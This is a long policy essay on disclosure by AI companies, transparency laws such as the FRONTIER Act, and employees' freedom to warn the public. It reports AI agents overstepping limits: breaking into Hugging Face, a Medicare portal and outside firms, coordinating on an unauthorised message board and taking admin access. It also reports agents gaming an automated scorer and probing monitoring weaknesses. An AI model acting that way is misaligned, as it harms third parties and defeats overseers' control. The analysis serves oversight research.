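Suppose 100 companies have each tested an unreleased model for safety. The scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a company can hide its score but can't lie about it. If every company stays silent, outsiders assume an average score of 50, so companies that scored above 50 gain by publishing. Outsiders then infer that the silent companies scored below 50, and assume an average of 25. Companies above 25 now gain by publishing too, which lowers the estimate for silent companies to 12.5. This continues until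 every company has published except the one with the lowest score, which has nothing to gain.

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), Ronald Dye showed that the argument fails when outsiders can't tell whether a company has anything to report. Suppose 25 of the 100 companies haven't run the test and can't prove that they haven't. Of the other 75, the 25 that scored below about 33 can hide their results. Outsiders then see 50 silent companies. Half are untested, with an expected score of 50, and half are hiding scores that average about 17, so outsiders' best estimate for any silent company is about 33. A company that scored 20 therefore looks better if it says nothing, and one that scored 40 looks better if it publishes. No company has a reason to change its behaviour, so the bad results stay secret.

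A company can hide less when outsiders are more confident that it has a result. If *q* is the share of companies with no result, companies hide scores below 100√*q* / (1 + √*q*). This cut-off is 33 when *q* is 25% and about 17 when *q* is 4%.

Dye's version fits unreleased models much better. Before the leak about Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had said nothing about the model's ability to break into computer systems. A company without such a model would also have been silent, so outsiders could learn nothing from Anthropic's silence.

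Legislators could fix part of this problem without making companies publish any results, by requiring each company to state which models it is using and which tests it has finished. Outsiders could then treat silence about the results as bad news. An employee could do the same by revealing only that a test had taken place. But requiring companies to publish results without requiring them to run tests can backfire, because a company can avoid bad results by not testing.

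Grossman and Milgrom also assumed that a company loses nothing by publishing. A company that worries about helping rivals may hide good results as well as bad ones, and its customers may not care enough about safety research to punish it for silence.

AI companies vary widely in how much they disclose. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) scored developers out of 100 on what they publish about their models and company practices. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. The 2025 index had new questions and covered some companies for the first time, so the lower average doesn't show that each company became more secretive. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. IBM's lead over the rest suggests that publishing this information is practical. Most of the big frontier companies scored in the middle, and Wan and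 colleagues suspect that these companies publish enough to avoid embarrassment but have little reason to do better. A company with a high score has published a lot, but it may still have left out the most worrying facts.

### What companies could say about internal models

A law that simply required companies to be transparent about their internal models would let them decide what that meant. Charnock and colleagues list questions for companies to answer, and pick out four as especially useful and fairly easy to answer. The table gives those four and some of the others.

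| Subject | Question to answer first | Other questions on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How do the abilities of internal models differ from those of public ones? | What share of the company's own AI use runs on internal models? |
| Use | What proportion of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how? | Do models work without human direction for seconds, minutes, hours or days? |
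| Safety measures | What safeguards apply to internal models? | Has the company tested whether a model can fool its monitors? |
| Governance | What worrying behaviour does the company look for, and how would it respond? | Which uses are forbidden, and roughly how many employees have access? |

Honest answers would have covered most of what Priya, the contractor in the earlier example, wanted to report.

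Charnock and colleagues want companies to publish a general summary and give sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators. They propose a new report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of internal models changes significantly. The provision for earlier reports matters because if Anthropic had reported on Mythos Preview 90 days after giving it to staff, the report would have appeared in late May, about seven weeks after Anthropic published its own account. An earlier report would have depended on Anthropic deciding that the change was significant.

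Disclosure could also do some harm. If a company reveals that it has moved much of its computing power to automated AI research, rivals may feel pressure to do the same. Charnock and colleagues also acknowledge that a company might examine its own practices less closely to avoid having to publish what it finds. They think confidential reports to outside experts would reduce both problems, which seems right, though the public would then learn less.

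### What the law requires

California's SB 53 makes frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar rules and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The European Union's code of practice sets a deadline of 2 to 15 days for reporting a serious incident, depending on its severity.

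These duties add to the confidential summaries of internal risks described earlier. Like those summaries, they mostly rely on the company to describe itself accurately.

Illinois has gone further with SB 315, the first state law to require an annual independent audit of whether a company follows its frontier AI safeguards, starting in 2028, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). An auditor can discover that a company skipped a test it had promised to run, but a company that never promised to run the test can pass the audit without doing so.

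Anthropic and OpenAI both took part in the negotiations over the Illinois law. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* argues that mandatory transparency could give policymakers the evidence to decide whether they need stricter rules. A company may sincerely believe this and also prefer reporting rules to stricter ones. Whatever a company's motives, a legal duty to disclose reduces the competitive disadvantage for companies that are already open, because their rivals have to publish too.

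### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), the federal bill mentioned earlier, would combine national disclosure rules with stronger outside checks. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, led by Jay Obernolte of California and Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who introduced it on July 23, 2026. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office describes three levels of duties, and each higher level includes the duties below it.

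| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report when releasing a new model, and tell the government about critical safety incidents |
| Large | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, undergo a yearly audit, and report risks from internal use |
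| Very large | Had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the past three years | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its safety measures are good enough |

The yearly audit resembles Illinois's, but the licensed verifier would be more useful because it would assess whether the company's framework and safeguards are adequate, so a company couldn't satisfy it just by keeping weak promises. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the verifier to report to the government and the company at least every six months, cover internal use as well as public releases, and describe any important limits on what it could see. Its lead assessor would have to certify that the report left out nothing material.

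The bill would also let a company redact a published report to protect trade secrets, safety mechanisms or national security, but the company would have to explain the redaction and send the government a complete copy. This would prevent most of the harm that supporters of confidentiality worry about, provided the government can keep the copies safe.

Secret models remain a weak point. The public report is due when a company makes a model available to others, so a company would not have to publish anything specific to a model it used only for its own work. It would send the government a confidential summary of internal risks, normally every three months. In a case like Mythos, officials and the verifier might know about the model for months before the public did.

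As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" in the areas it covers. Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, although the word "new" might seem to spare existing laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety. He still thought it would do more harm than good as written, because it would override so many state laws. That draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years.

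On November 19, Trahan outlined her proposal to let more protective state rules stand, but she had not released its full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Her revisions would also let federal officials order a company to correct inadequate safeguards. Matt Schruers, who heads an industry trade group, wants one national standard, while Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wants Congress to match the strongest state protections, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

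Trahan's revision looks better because nobody yet knows which disclosures are most useful, and states can correct a mistake faster than Congress usually does. A single standard would, however, make companies' reports easier to compare.

The bill may well not pass in any form this year. Saxena reported that Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could reach a vote in December. Democrats could also hold out for a stronger bill in the next Congress. Ted Lieu, who is about to join the House Democratic leadership, is already drafting his own bill on AI testing, auditing and disclosure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

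### Evaluators inside the companies

Two companies have promised a different sort of check without waiting for a law. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for embedded third-party evaluators, or outside assessors who work within an AI company. He committed Anthropic to having them whether or not its rivals did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026).

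An evaluator with ongoing access can notice things that a company would leave out of a report. The access the two companies gave before the pledge was valuable but temporary. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several vulnerabilities the company hadn't known about, as Charnock and colleagues recount. METR and Redwood Research also investigated the July attack by OpenAI's agents after it happened. To deliver on the pledge, the companies would have to give evaluators continuous access, name them, and publish what they may see and say. Outsiders can't judge the pledge's value without those terms.

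The hardest term to agree on is probably what evaluators may say. *Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay by someone who had just run a long project to inform the public about loss-of-control risk, complains that evaluators like METR have to justify in advance every piece of information they want to publish. An embedded evaluator would learn more and so have more to justify. In practice she would become another insider with a confidentiality agreement, though her salary and career would depend less on the company.

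### Who checks that a disclosure is complete?

Omissions from a safety report are harder to find than false statements, because readers don't know what to look for. Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders may be unable to verify what a company reports about its internal models. They think companies still have only weak incentives to mislead, since the reports create a written record that regulators could use if the claims later turned out to be false. This is reassuring only if someone eventually discovers the truth, and that will often be someone who worked at the company.

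The FRONTIER Act shows how often even a well-designed law depends on employees. It forbids companies from knowingly giving a false impression in the reports they publish with new models, and this ban should cover many misleading omissions. But to prove the company knew, a prosecutor would need internal messages or a witness. A company must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe one has happened, but it can learn this only if an employee or a monitoring system notices the incident. Auditors could demand any records and interviews they reasonably needed, but they would have to know which records to demand and whom to interview.

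The bill would partly address this by creating a confidential way for any member of the public, presumably including an employee, to report a critical safety incident. The government would have to review every report from a company but could ignore reports from anyone else. An employee's report might be the only sign that her company had left something out, so officials should have to read it.

In the earlier numerical example, free speech cut the expected loss from 20 units to 14. The same example gives a rough idea of how far disclosure could replace warnings. Of every 100 companies, 20 have inadequate safety measures. Suppose that companies must publish reports, and that these reveal the problem at 12 of the 20 and raise no false alarms. Outsiders delay those 12 models and miss the other 8, so the expected loss is 0.12 × 30 + 0.08 × 100 = 11.6 units, even if staff stay silent.

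If staff can also warn the public as often as before, they reveal about 5 of the remaining 8 problems and raise 8 false alarms. The expected loss falls to about 10.6. With the reports in place, free speech reduces the loss by only 1 unit, compared with 6 when there were no reports. If the reports revealed more than about 14 of the 20 problems, outsiders would do better to ignore the warnings, because most would be false alarms.

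This calculation assumes that companies write equally honest reports whether or not their staff can contradict them. Suppose instead that the reports reveal only 6 of the 20 problems when staff can't speak, because companies know they are unlikely to be caught. The expected loss is then 15.8, and letting staff speak reduces it by about 5. Most of this benefit comes from companies reporting problems they would otherwise have left out, so it could be large even if hardly any employee ever spoke.

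Disclosure duties also reduce how much an employee has to reveal to raise a concern. Without a published report, she may need to describe a model's abilities and the company's safeguards before anyone can understand the problem. If the company has already published that information, she may only need to say that it ran a test and left it out of the report. Outsiders can then ask the company for the result, and she has revealed almost nothing that a rival could use.

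## Do insiders know things that outsiders cannot find out?

An employee's warning is most useful when outsiders would not otherwise have learned the same thing in time. If victims, journalists and researchers soon discover whatever matters about an AI company, gagging its staff does the public little harm. One way to test whether they do is to look at facts that eventually came out and check how long they took and who revealed them.

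A company usually takes some time to learn what has happened, and then more time to tell anyone. Employees who are free to speak can shorten only the second delay, so the table gives the delay from when the company knew, where the dates allow it.

| What happened | When | When the company knew | When the public knew | Delay after the company knew | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft tested an early GPT-4 in India without a safety board's approval | 2022 | 2022 (Microsoft) | June 2024 | At least 17 months | A former OpenAI employee told a newspaper |
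| OpenAI launched ChatGPT without telling its board beforehand, according to a director | November 2022 | November 2022 | May 2024 | 18 months | The former director said so on a podcast |
| A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages | Early 2023 | By April 2023 | July 2024 | About 15 months | Unnamed sources told a newspaper |
| OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly went without promised computing power | 2023–2024 | As it happened | May 2024 | Up to 10 months | A resignation, then a press report |
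| OpenAI squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week, according to staff | Spring 2024 | As it happened | July 2024 | About 2 months | Employees told a newspaper |
| Anthropic gave its staff Claude Mythos Preview | February 24, 2026 | Same day | March 26 | 30 days | Anthropic exposed a draft by accident |
| Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations during tests | From April 2026 | Unclear | July 30 | At most 4 months | Anthropic disclosed it |
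| Google's Gemini got into three companies during a test | May 2026 | Unclear | About September 19 | Less than 5 months | A press report, which Google confirmed |
| OpenAI's agents exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission | May 2026 | About May 26 (one team) | August 5 | About 10 weeks | OpenAI told a conference |
| An OpenAI agent got into an Australian Medicare portal | June 18, 2026 | By August 12 | September 23 | At least 6 weeks | Australia's prime minister announced it |
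| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | July 11–13, 2026 | July 20 | July 16 (the attack), July 21 (the culprit) | 1 day | The victim, then OpenAI |

### Revelations about OpenAI from 2022 to 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo told the New York Times in June 2024 that Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India without waiting for approval from the two companies' joint safety board. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used OpenAI's models, but confirmed after the article appeared that some of the results had come from an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

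Outsiders had seen part of this. In November 2022 a user complained on Microsoft's public support forum about a rude chatbot called Sydney, very likely part of the same tests. The user could describe how the chatbot behaved but could not have known which model it ran on or that anyone had skipped a review. Without someone who knew about the board, Microsoft's denial might well have gone uncorrected.

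Even a company's directors can lack information that its staff have. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board when ChatGPT came out, said in May 2024 that the board had learned of the launch on Twitter. Sam Altman said he disagreed significantly with her recollection. Bret Taylor, the board's chair by then, replied that a law firm's review had found that the earlier board did not dismiss Altman because of concerns about product safety. He did not say whether directors had known about the launch beforehand.

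The New York Times also revealed the 2023 intrusion, in which a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details from staff discussions about its technology, but nothing from the systems where the company builds its models. Executives told the board, and told staff at a company-wide meeting in April 2023. They did not tell the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken no customer or partner data and they believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. Outside experts could have questioned that belief if they had known about it. OpenAI said it had dealt with the incident before Leopold Aschenbrenner joined and that the security concerns he raised had not led to his dismissal, which contradicts his account.

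In July 2023, OpenAI publicly promised its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured to that point, spread over four years. The public couldn't see whether the company kept that promise. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that his group had been struggling for computing power. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had a lot more to do. Fortune later reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and never came close to providing the promised share.

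In July 2024, employees told the Washington Post that OpenAI had compressed GPT-4o's safety testing into one week to meet a May launch date, and had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners on safety, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

The evidence for these five cases varies. Microsoft confirmed the India test and OpenAI acknowledged the intrusion, but the other three depend largely on former insiders or unnamed sources, and OpenAI disputed at least part of two of them. In all five cases, no outsider suffered a loss that would have led anyone to investigate. For example, people can use GPT-4o for years without learning how long OpenAI spent testing it.

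### The Medicare portal

In the 2026 incidents, by contrast, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) got into other people's computers, so the owners had at least a chance of noticing.

In June OpenAI had an internal model research public spending on medicines. On June 18 the model got past the blocks on a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare health insurance scheme, and read some non-public files. The Australian government and OpenAI both say they found no evidence that it reached patient records. The later dates come from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister gave parliament in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets these out in order.

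OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. On September 10 it emailed Services Australia's public inbox for security tips. Staff saw the email about 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on September 15. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office heard on September 19, and he announced the breach on September 23, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

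The public therefore waited 97 days. OpenAI didn't know about the breach for up to 55 of those days. It then knew for at least 29 days before telling the Australian government, which knew for another 13 days before the public did. An employee willing to speak could have shortened the 29 days but not the 55. OpenAI said it had spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Albanese said Altman had conceded that the company's protocols were not good enough.

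On September 16, while Australian officials were still working out what had happened, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six reports, none of which covered the Medicare breach. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* explains that OpenAI puts incidents affecting a third party on a "Slow Track" for security reasons. This is sensible while a vulnerability is unfixed, but it means outsiders can wait longest to learn about the incidents that matter most to them.

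Australian officials wanted to control the timing as well. Garrett McDonald, the agency's chief information security officer, planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach unless both sides agreed. This gives some support to Kokotajlo's worry that a government might help to keep a secret, although this secret lasted less than two weeks.

Google and Anthropic had similar incidents. Google confirmed around September 19, after a press report, that Gemini had got into three companies' systems during a test in May. Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had broken into outside organisations during tests dating back to April. That was nine days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI's admission may have made it easier, or more urgent, for Anthropic to check its own records. Without firm dates for when Google and Anthropic found out,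 outsiders can't tell how long either company knew before disclosing.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. The case is unusually well documented, and each company learned things that the other didn't know.

| Date | What people at OpenAI knew | What outsiders knew |
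|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team had seen an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet | Nothing |
| June 27 | Responders had linked suspicious activity to the message board, and let the test continue | Nothing |
| July 5–6 | Responders had found that agents had taken over a shared server | The maker of the server's software knew of a security hole |
| July 11–16 | Nobody had noticed the attack | Hugging Face had detected an intruder, and announced it on July 16 |
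| July 20–21 | Investigators had traced the attack to OpenAI's own agents | Hugging Face knew on July 20 and the public on July 21 |
| August 5 | Investigation continuing | The public knew that the agents' messages went back to May |
| August 26 | Investigation largely complete | The public knew that about 700 agents had taken part |

Hugging Face found the intrusion with its own monitoring. The company said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that autonomous AI agents had run the attack from start to finish, but that it did not know which model powered them. Hugging Face used AI to go through more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstructed the attack in hours rather than days.

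OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as an ordinary customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to strange activity in a test of its models' hacking ability. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, on July 20 investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The companies needed each other's evidence to be reasonably sure they were looking at the same attack.

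Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing a Wall Street Journal report, puts the delay at roughly ten days. OpenAI says it did not know about the link for nearly all of that time and told Hugging Face on the day it found it. If no employee knew about the link, none could have revealed it earlier. But we have only OpenAI's word for this, because the outside reviewers who later examined the attack did not examine how the company had investigated it.

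People at OpenAI did know about several warning signs. During training in May, agents had begun leaving notes for one another on a shared server, and by May 26 some had used it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed around that time. A month later, on-call staff concluded that they did not need to stop a test in which agents were doing similar things. After an outage on July 4, responders found that agents had gained administrator access. The responders took the server offline and fixed the vulnerability. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not then appreciate the agents' message board or its significance. Testing resumed on July 7, and the relevant activity began the next day.

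OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have led it to respond earlier. A member of the team that noticed the messages in May had information worth sharing with an outside expert seven weeks before the attack, though she may not have realised it. This is also the part of the story that outsiders were least likely to discover. Fortune (2026) reported it in August, after two OpenAI employees described it at the Black Hat security conference. They presumably had much less reason to do so before the attack on Hugging Face made the company explain itself.

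### What the outside reviewers could see

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, to examine the agents' behaviour. Two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, in three visits between July 30 and August 16. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack. People had previously believed that one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

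The reviewers also disagreed with OpenAI about the agents' motive. OpenAI said the agents were trying to steal the answers to a test, and Fortune (2026) had given much the same explanation in July, after Hugging Face published its technical report. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the answers. They concluded that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could pass those answers off as legitimate. The difference matters for safety because an agent that tries to hide how it got an answer is harder to supervise than one that merely copies it. Nobody could have corrected the explanation without the agents' written reasoning, which only OpenAI had.

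How much the reviewers saw depended heavily on their persistence. They had planned to stay two days. OpenAI first gave them about 80 transcripts, which record an agent's actions and reasoning, and then about 200 more. The full set of message board entries arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, the reviewers wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions. On a second visit, they began tracing messages back to the agents that had sent them and saw that most of those agents were missing from the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the analysis and found that the transcripts they had covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, including some the reviewers already had, which brought the coverage to a little over 90%.

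If the review had ended on schedule, it would have missed about 70% of what the agents did. OpenAI may not have been hiding anything, since its own investigation was still under way and it had picked the first transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion. The reviewers discovered the size of the gap only because they could compare the transcripts with a second source, the message board. An outsider who receives a single set of records usually has no second source to compare it with.

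Other limits remained throughout:

- **Scope.** The reviewers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, mostly about July 7 to 13. The events in May were out of scope, as were the agents' later takeover of parts of OpenAI's own systems, the quality of its safeguards and its plans to fix them.
- **Causes.** The reviewers did not investigate how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether it belonged to a wider pattern.
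- **Access.** They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or put questions to the internal model behind about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't use that model any longer either.
- **Publication.** OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the review. It removed some details about how the internal model was trained and used, and the reviewers said that no other important redaction had gone unmentioned.
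- **Analysis.** There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model that had itself taken part in the attack. They could not rule out that it had misled them.

These terms were still better than some earlier ones. When METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's safety tests for the open model gpt-oss, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. The Hugging Face reviewers took no payment, spoke to nine researchers in some depth and published on the same day as OpenAI, without seeing the company's report first. They praised the exercise as a precedent. OpenAI later dismissed the employee who had been the reviewers' technical contact, for reasons the two sides dispute, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

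The two published accounts together still left gaps. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had not published the instructions it gave the agents. The reviewers summarised them as clear orders to use only one intended method. The Decoder reports that METR now wants investigators of future incidents to be able to search a company's training data for similar behaviour. This would show whether the behaviour was isolated or something the company had been teaching its models by mistake.

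### What outsiders can find for themselves

Hugging Face's detection of the attack is good evidence that outsiders can find some things out for themselves. A company with good monitoring can discover an intrusion within days and announce it without the AI developer's permission. A supporter of confidentiality could fairly say that no whistleblower was needed. But Services Australia, which has its own systems and a security team, seems not to have noticed the agent in its portal for almost three months, until OpenAI told it. And a victim can see only what an intruder did on the victim's machines, not what had been happening on the developer's machines for the previous two months.

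Anyone can study a model once it is on sale. When Hugging Face tried to use released models to analyse the attack, the companies' safeguards blocked its requests because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face published that finding in the same announcement. With so many people probing released models, a company would struggle to hide a common fault in a popular one for long. An insider who reports such a fault probably lets the public know only a few weeks sooner.

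Government testers can sometimes do this earlier. In September the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with some safeguards switched off, had attacked simulated targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs without being asked to. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). No employee had to leak this valuable finding. But the institute needed the developer's cooperation to get an unreleased model in that form, so its tests show what outsiders can learn when a company gives them access.

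Kwon and Casper pointed out that models that stay inside the company are harder to check, because regulators have to know what to ask for. The agents' messages in May, for example, came from training runs that no customer or regulator had reason to ask about.

### Which facts stay hidden longest

An attack on an outside organisation tends to become public within days if the victim notices it, and within weeks or months otherwise. Facts about how a company makes decisions can take far longer. Three of the five older cases stayed out of the press for more than a year, including one that executives had announced to the whole staff. Outsiders cannot observe a skipped approval or a refused request for computing power, and the company has little reason to mention either.

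Near misses are probably the hardest for outsiders to learn about, since they harm nobody and the people who see them may not think them important. OpenAI described the events of May only after a much worse event in July. If its agents had failed to get into Hugging Face, the public might still know nothing about the message board. Outsiders have no good way to tell whether other companies have had many similar episodes or hardly any.

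Staff opinion can also stay private for a long time, even when many employees agree. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, one employee wrote in a group chat that his warning was "what we've all been saying", according to The Irish Times. Outsiders currently have to judge staff opinion from the few people who speak publicly. They could learn more without any leak, for example if companies let an independent body survey their employees anonymously each year.

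The delays look shorter in 2026 than before, but the improvement may not be real. A list drawn up in December 2026 can include an event from May only if it became public within seven months. The India test, the ChatGPT launch and the 2023 intrusion would all have been missing from a similar list made seven months after they happened. This list is missing any 2026 events that were kept secret equally well, as well as everything that will never become public.

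Most of the facts that took longest to emerge were not trade secrets. A rival would gain almost nothing from learning that Microsoft skipped a review, that a board read about a product on Twitter or that a safety team ran short of computing power. The 2023 intrusion comes closest to an exception, because the hacker took technical details, but the New York Times reported the theft without printing them. So a rule that protected only model weights, technical methods and unfixed security holes would still have let insiders reveal all five of the older cases.

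## Do the restrictions keep people quiet?

Insiders revealed all five of the older facts about OpenAI, so the restrictions don't silence everyone. They may still silence most people, or stop them from saying the most useful things. A chilling effect occurs when people keep quiet about things they may lawfully say because they fear the consequences. It is hard to measure because someone who decides not to speak usually tells nobody. The best evidence would compare what similar people say with and without a restriction. OpenAI's exit agreements allow a rough comparison, because the company used them in secret for years and then dropped them within a week of the news getting out.

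### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, former employees gave Vox reporter Kelsey Piper hundreds of pages of documents about leaving OpenAI, including a separation letter and a contract called a general release, both from OpenAI (2024).

In the letter, the company told departing employees that they had 60 days to sign a release or lose the equity that had already vested. A release is a promise not to sue, and companies often ask for one in return for severance pay. OpenAI offered nothing extra. All that an employee received for signing was the equity she had already earned. In return she accepted these terms:

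| Term | What the employee agreed to |
|---|---|
| Release of claims | Give up almost every legal claim against OpenAI, including claims for retaliation and whistleblowing |
| Non-disparagement | Make no disparaging statement about OpenAI to any third party, with no end date |
| Secrecy | Never reveal the agreement's terms, except to a lawyer, tax adviser, accountant or close family, and accept liability if any of them did |
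| Confidentiality | Keep all proprietary information secret, including information about staffing, practices and "philosophies" |
| Penalty | Pay for any damage to OpenAI, and return the equity, if OpenAI established a breach |

She could still give information to government agencies and take part in their investigations, so the agreement did more to keep information from the public than from regulators. However, whistleblowers later complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission about OpenAI's agreements.

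According to Whistleblower Network News, Piper wrote that a former employee could break the agreement by telling a friend that OpenAI's latest public research paper was poor. This may be slightly exaggerated, since the leaked version covers only statements made in a manner "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". But that version makes no exception for true statements or public facts, and few people would risk their savings on how an arbitrator might interpret one phrase.

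Piper's second article, which North County Cruisers reposted, describes how OpenAI got people to sign. In two cases the documents expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week to review them, a representative said the company required a signature within the seven days. Another employee asked for two more weeks and learned that not signing could affect their equity. A California employment lawyer told Piper that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

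When one employee refused to sign and found a lawyer, OpenAI changed its threat and told him he wouldn't be able to take part in tender offers, the occasional events at which a private company lets people sell their equity. OpenAI's shares don't trade on a stock exchange, so without these sales his equity might be useless to him for years.

Most people gave in, according to Piper. Daniel Kokotajlo refused. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported that month that he said he had given up equity to be able to criticise the company. OpenAI says it has never cancelled anyone's vested equity, even when people didn't sign. If so, the threat worked without OpenAI carrying it out, and an employee with a week to decide couldn't have known that OpenAI wouldn't.

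Sam Altman apologised on May 18 and said he hadn't known about the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that it dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. Yet Kwon had signed the separation letter, which stated the 60-day rule plainly. In April 2023, Altman had signed the incorporation documents of the holding company that managed the equity. Those documents let the company cut to zero the vested equity of anyone it dismissed, and choose who could join tender offers. OpenAI didn't answer when Piper asked whether Altman's signature contradicted his apology.

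The signatures make it hard to blame the threat on a junior administrator, but they don't prove that Altman knew about it, because chief executives sign many documents they haven't read closely. OpenAI then promised to remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard paperwork and to release former staff from it, except those it had promised not to criticise in return.

### What outsiders could learn from silence

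Within days of that promise, volunteers published *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a list of former staff. They estimated that more than 500 people might have signed the agreement. Only five had publicly said that OpenAI had released them from it. The name comes from "warrant canaries", statements on companies' websites that they have received no secret government demand for data. If a company removes its canary, readers can guess that it has received one. The volunteers hoped that each person who said they were free to speak would make the others' silence more informative.

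It didn't work very well, because hardly anyone made a declaration. Piper joined the discussion and said she was confident that OpenAI had released nearly everyone. She had spoken to about half a dozen former employees before the change, and all of them later told her that the company had released them. If she was right, only about 1% of the people OpenAI released had said so publicly. At that rate, an outsider who thought there was a 90% chance that OpenAI had released a particular person should lower that estimate only to 89.9% after hearing nothing from that person.

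Before May 2024 outsiders were even worse off, because they didn't know the agreements existed. For some people, the secrecy clause outlasted the release. One early employee got an email cancelling the non-disparagement clause but not the duty to keep the agreement secret. That employee said nothing publicly until OpenAI's human resources department gave permission.

The list included people who by then held senior posts at the American and British governments' AI safety institutes, though the volunteers didn't know which of them had signed. Jacob Hilton, who had signed such an agreement himself, replied that publicly criticising companies isn't usually part of those jobs. Others argued that nobody can fully trust an official's judgement of a company if she has secretly promised not to criticise it. They seem right, because the public can't check whether the promise influenced her.

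Some of those who signed say the agreement made little difference to them. Beth Barnes didn't think it had ever occurred to her that OpenAI could take back her equity, and she had assumed that the clause didn't cover reasonable, factual criticism. Hilton suspected that some people never noticed the clause. Barnes thought that ordinary confidentiality agreements and companies' informal power did more to silence people. For example, a company can collaborate less with a critic or make life harder for the critic's friends who still work there.

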